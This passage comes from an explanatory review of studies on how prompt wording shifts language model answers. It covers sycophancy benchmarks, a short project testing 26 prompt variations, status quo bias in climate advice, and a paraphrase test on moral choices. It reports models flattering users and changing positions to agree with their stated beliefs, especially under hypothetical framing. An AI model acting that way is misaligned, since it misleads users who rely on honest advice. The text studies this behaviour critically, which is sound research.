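The two-step method probably works so well because it removes the user's belief from the question, so the model has no stated belief to agree with. This is useful when the belief has no bearing on the answer, but sometimes the belief is relevant. One of the 40 topics was stopping prescribed medication. A user who is convinced that this is a personal choice may need a firmer warning than one who is only asking, and the rewritten question would hide that difference. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting could alter what the user meant, particularly on health.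 They also tested only single exchanges, with prompts written by a model.

### Twenty-six variations in five days

A small project in 2026 tested many more kinds of framing. Participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers had five days to run it, and spent about 100 hours of combined work and $80 on the final tests. They used two prompts from MASK, which tests honesty; two from APE, which tests whether a model tries to persuade the user; and three from their own sycophancy test. They had GPT-4o mini write 26 variations of the prompts, with changes ranging from typing errors and formatting to sentiment. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times, and judge models scored the replies.

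Most variations raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others, and an effect found in one test usually didn't appear in others. The participants had expected more capable models to be less affected, and deeper changes to have larger effects than superficial ones, but the results supported neither expectation.

The design could have missed anything but a large effect in a single model. MASK and APE replies were scored yes or no, and each result for one model and one variation rests on eight replies, compared with 40 for the original prompts. If a model is honest half the time, the difference between its scores on a variation and on the original prompts has a standard error of about 19 points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. With 14 models, 26 variations and three tests, there are 1,092 differences, and about 55 would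 look significant at the 5% level by chance. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that capability and depth of change don't matter.

The 20 repeats allowed a more useful comparison. The participants measured the size of each change, ignoring its direction, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel out. This measure is above zero even when the wording has no effect, because scores vary between identical runs. Suppose a model's sycophancy scores, from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2 between identical runs. The average of four runs will then typically differ from the average of 20 others by about 0.09. An average change of 0.09 under a new wording would be no more than noise would produce, while 0.20 would suggest that the wording mattered.

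By this comparison, the variations changed sycophancy scores more than repetition did in almost all models. The same was true of most models on the other two tests, but less clearly. Wording seems to have affected behaviour in ways that depended on the model and prompt.

One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently raised sycophancy scores, and raised them more in less capable models. The participants warn that they picked this result out of many and that a few weak Llama models account for much of the trend. The trend also conflicts with the 2023 paper, in which larger models were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer, though that paper tested an earlier generation of Google models.

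Repeating a prompt can't make up for testing so few situations. Suppose the effect of hypothetical framing varies from one situation to another with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over three situations then has a standard error of 5.8 points, however often each model answers them, compared with 1.6 points for 40 situations, the number in the study by Dubois and colleagues. The sycophancy result could therefore reflect the three prompts the participants happened to choose.

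### The same policy, new or already in force

Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for it in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in Environmental Research Communications in 2026. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), on the science news site ScholarPeer, describes one pair of prompts. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

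The researchers wrote 24 scenarios that set emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 replies. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

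The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) misreports this as "7.5 times more likely", though 70% is only about twice 34%. The odds ratio calculated from those two averages is also lower, at 4.5. The 7.5 figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares replies within each scenario and chatbot, which usually gives a higher ratio than pooled averages do.

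A tendency to answer "no" could produce the same result. In Anthropocene Magazine's examples, the question is either "should we implement" or "should we repeal". A model that answers "no" to both rejects the new policy and keeps the old one, even if it has no preference for the status quo. At least some models have this tendency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral advice of models with that of people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured "no", so a logically equivalent rewording of a question could reverse their recommendation. People didn't show the same pattern. The models were also more likely than people to favour doing nothing, so both tendencies may have contributed to the Waterloo result. Also asking "should we keep this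 policy?" would help separate them, because a bias towards "no" would then count against the existing policy.

People also have a status quo bias. In the experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling. Participants rated it lower when it was planned than when it was already in place.

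Some of this preference can be reasonable. Introducing a new policy has costs that have already been paid for an existing one, and repealing a policy can disrupt people who have adapted to it. According to Anthropocene Magazine, the researchers don't want developers to remove the bias altogether, because it can be beneficial in some contexts. But switching costs may not justify a gap of 36 points, particularly if the prompts don't include any. A tester could add a sentence saying that starting or ending the policy costs nothing, and any remaining gap would be much harder to justify.

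The researchers also asked chatbots for consumer advice, but the results were less clear. The chatbots were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one before, though the researchers call this finding tentative. This may be flattery, but previous owners are also more likely to have a charger at home. Recipe and heating recommendations showed no strong sign of status quo bias.

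### Paraphrases that hardly moved the average

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable effect from rewording alone. Its benchmark has 285 prompts about everyday choices between helping a person or animal who faces little risk and saving an object about to be damaged. In one, rain is falling on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would move under an awning first while the other waits a minute. The researchers recorded which of the two faced greater physical damage, but they don't treat saving it as the morally correct choice.

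To test the effect of wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase every prompt once, keeping all the facts and the order of the two actions. Two judge models checked that each paraphrase had the same meaning and constraints as the original, read naturally and differed substantially in wording. The researchers discarded paraphrases that either judge rejected, which left 262. They read 50 of these themselves and found no changes of meaning. Four models answered each paraphrase four times.

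| Share of replies that put the person or animal first | Original (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 | −6.3 to 0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | 2.1 | −4.8 to 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 to 3.8 |
| JEV | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 | −22.3 to 9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, as do the intervals for a second measure, the share of prompts on which the model put the person or animal first in at least one of four replies.

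These results are evidence against the idea that any rewording will substantially change a model's behaviour, but they don't prove that paraphrasing had no effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval only just includes zero. For JEV, it is wide enough to include a fall of 22 points. The figures are also averages over many prompts, so individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Each prompt had only one paraphrase, so the test can't measure how much the choices would vary over several wordings. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested.

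A model's steady answer is more reassuring if tests also show that it changes when there is good reason. To check that the models weren't ignoring the details, the same paper included ten control scenes with the facts changed so that the person or animal faced the greater danger. In one, a cat that had been jumping onto a carpet was now falling from a high balcony, while the cup was heading for a padded box. All nine models in the main study then helped the person or animal in at least 85% of replies, and JEV and four others did so every time.

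### Which changed answers are faults

Li and colleagues' paraphrases preserve a prompt's meaning, as do typing errors that leave it readable. If such changes alter a model's recommendation more than rerunning the identical prompt does, that is a fault, even though nobody knows the right recommendation. The same applies to the yes/no rewordings PsyPost describes. If a model advises against both allowing a practice and banning it, its answers contradict each other, whichever policy is better.

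"I believe" and "the user believes" also convey the same information when the same user writes them, so the small increase in sycophancy with "I" is hard to justify. One possible justification is that people rarely call themselves "the user", so a model may interpret "the user believes" as a statement about someone else.

Turning a question into a statement of belief tells the model what the user thinks, so the reply can reasonably mention the belief, explain why it might be wrong or adopt a different tone. But an unknown user's opinion is weak evidence on a debatable question, so the model's own position should hardly change. The rubric used by Dubois and colleagues adds flattery and agreement into one total, which makes it hard to tell whether the model changed its manner or its position. Scoring the two separately would make faults easier to identify.

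A hypothetical framing should matter even less to the model's position. It may lower the stakes, because nobody is about to act on the advice, and that could excuse a less urgent tone. But it doesn't improve a bad argument, so a model that criticises a real plan and endorses the same plan as a hypothetical has made a mistake in one of its replies.
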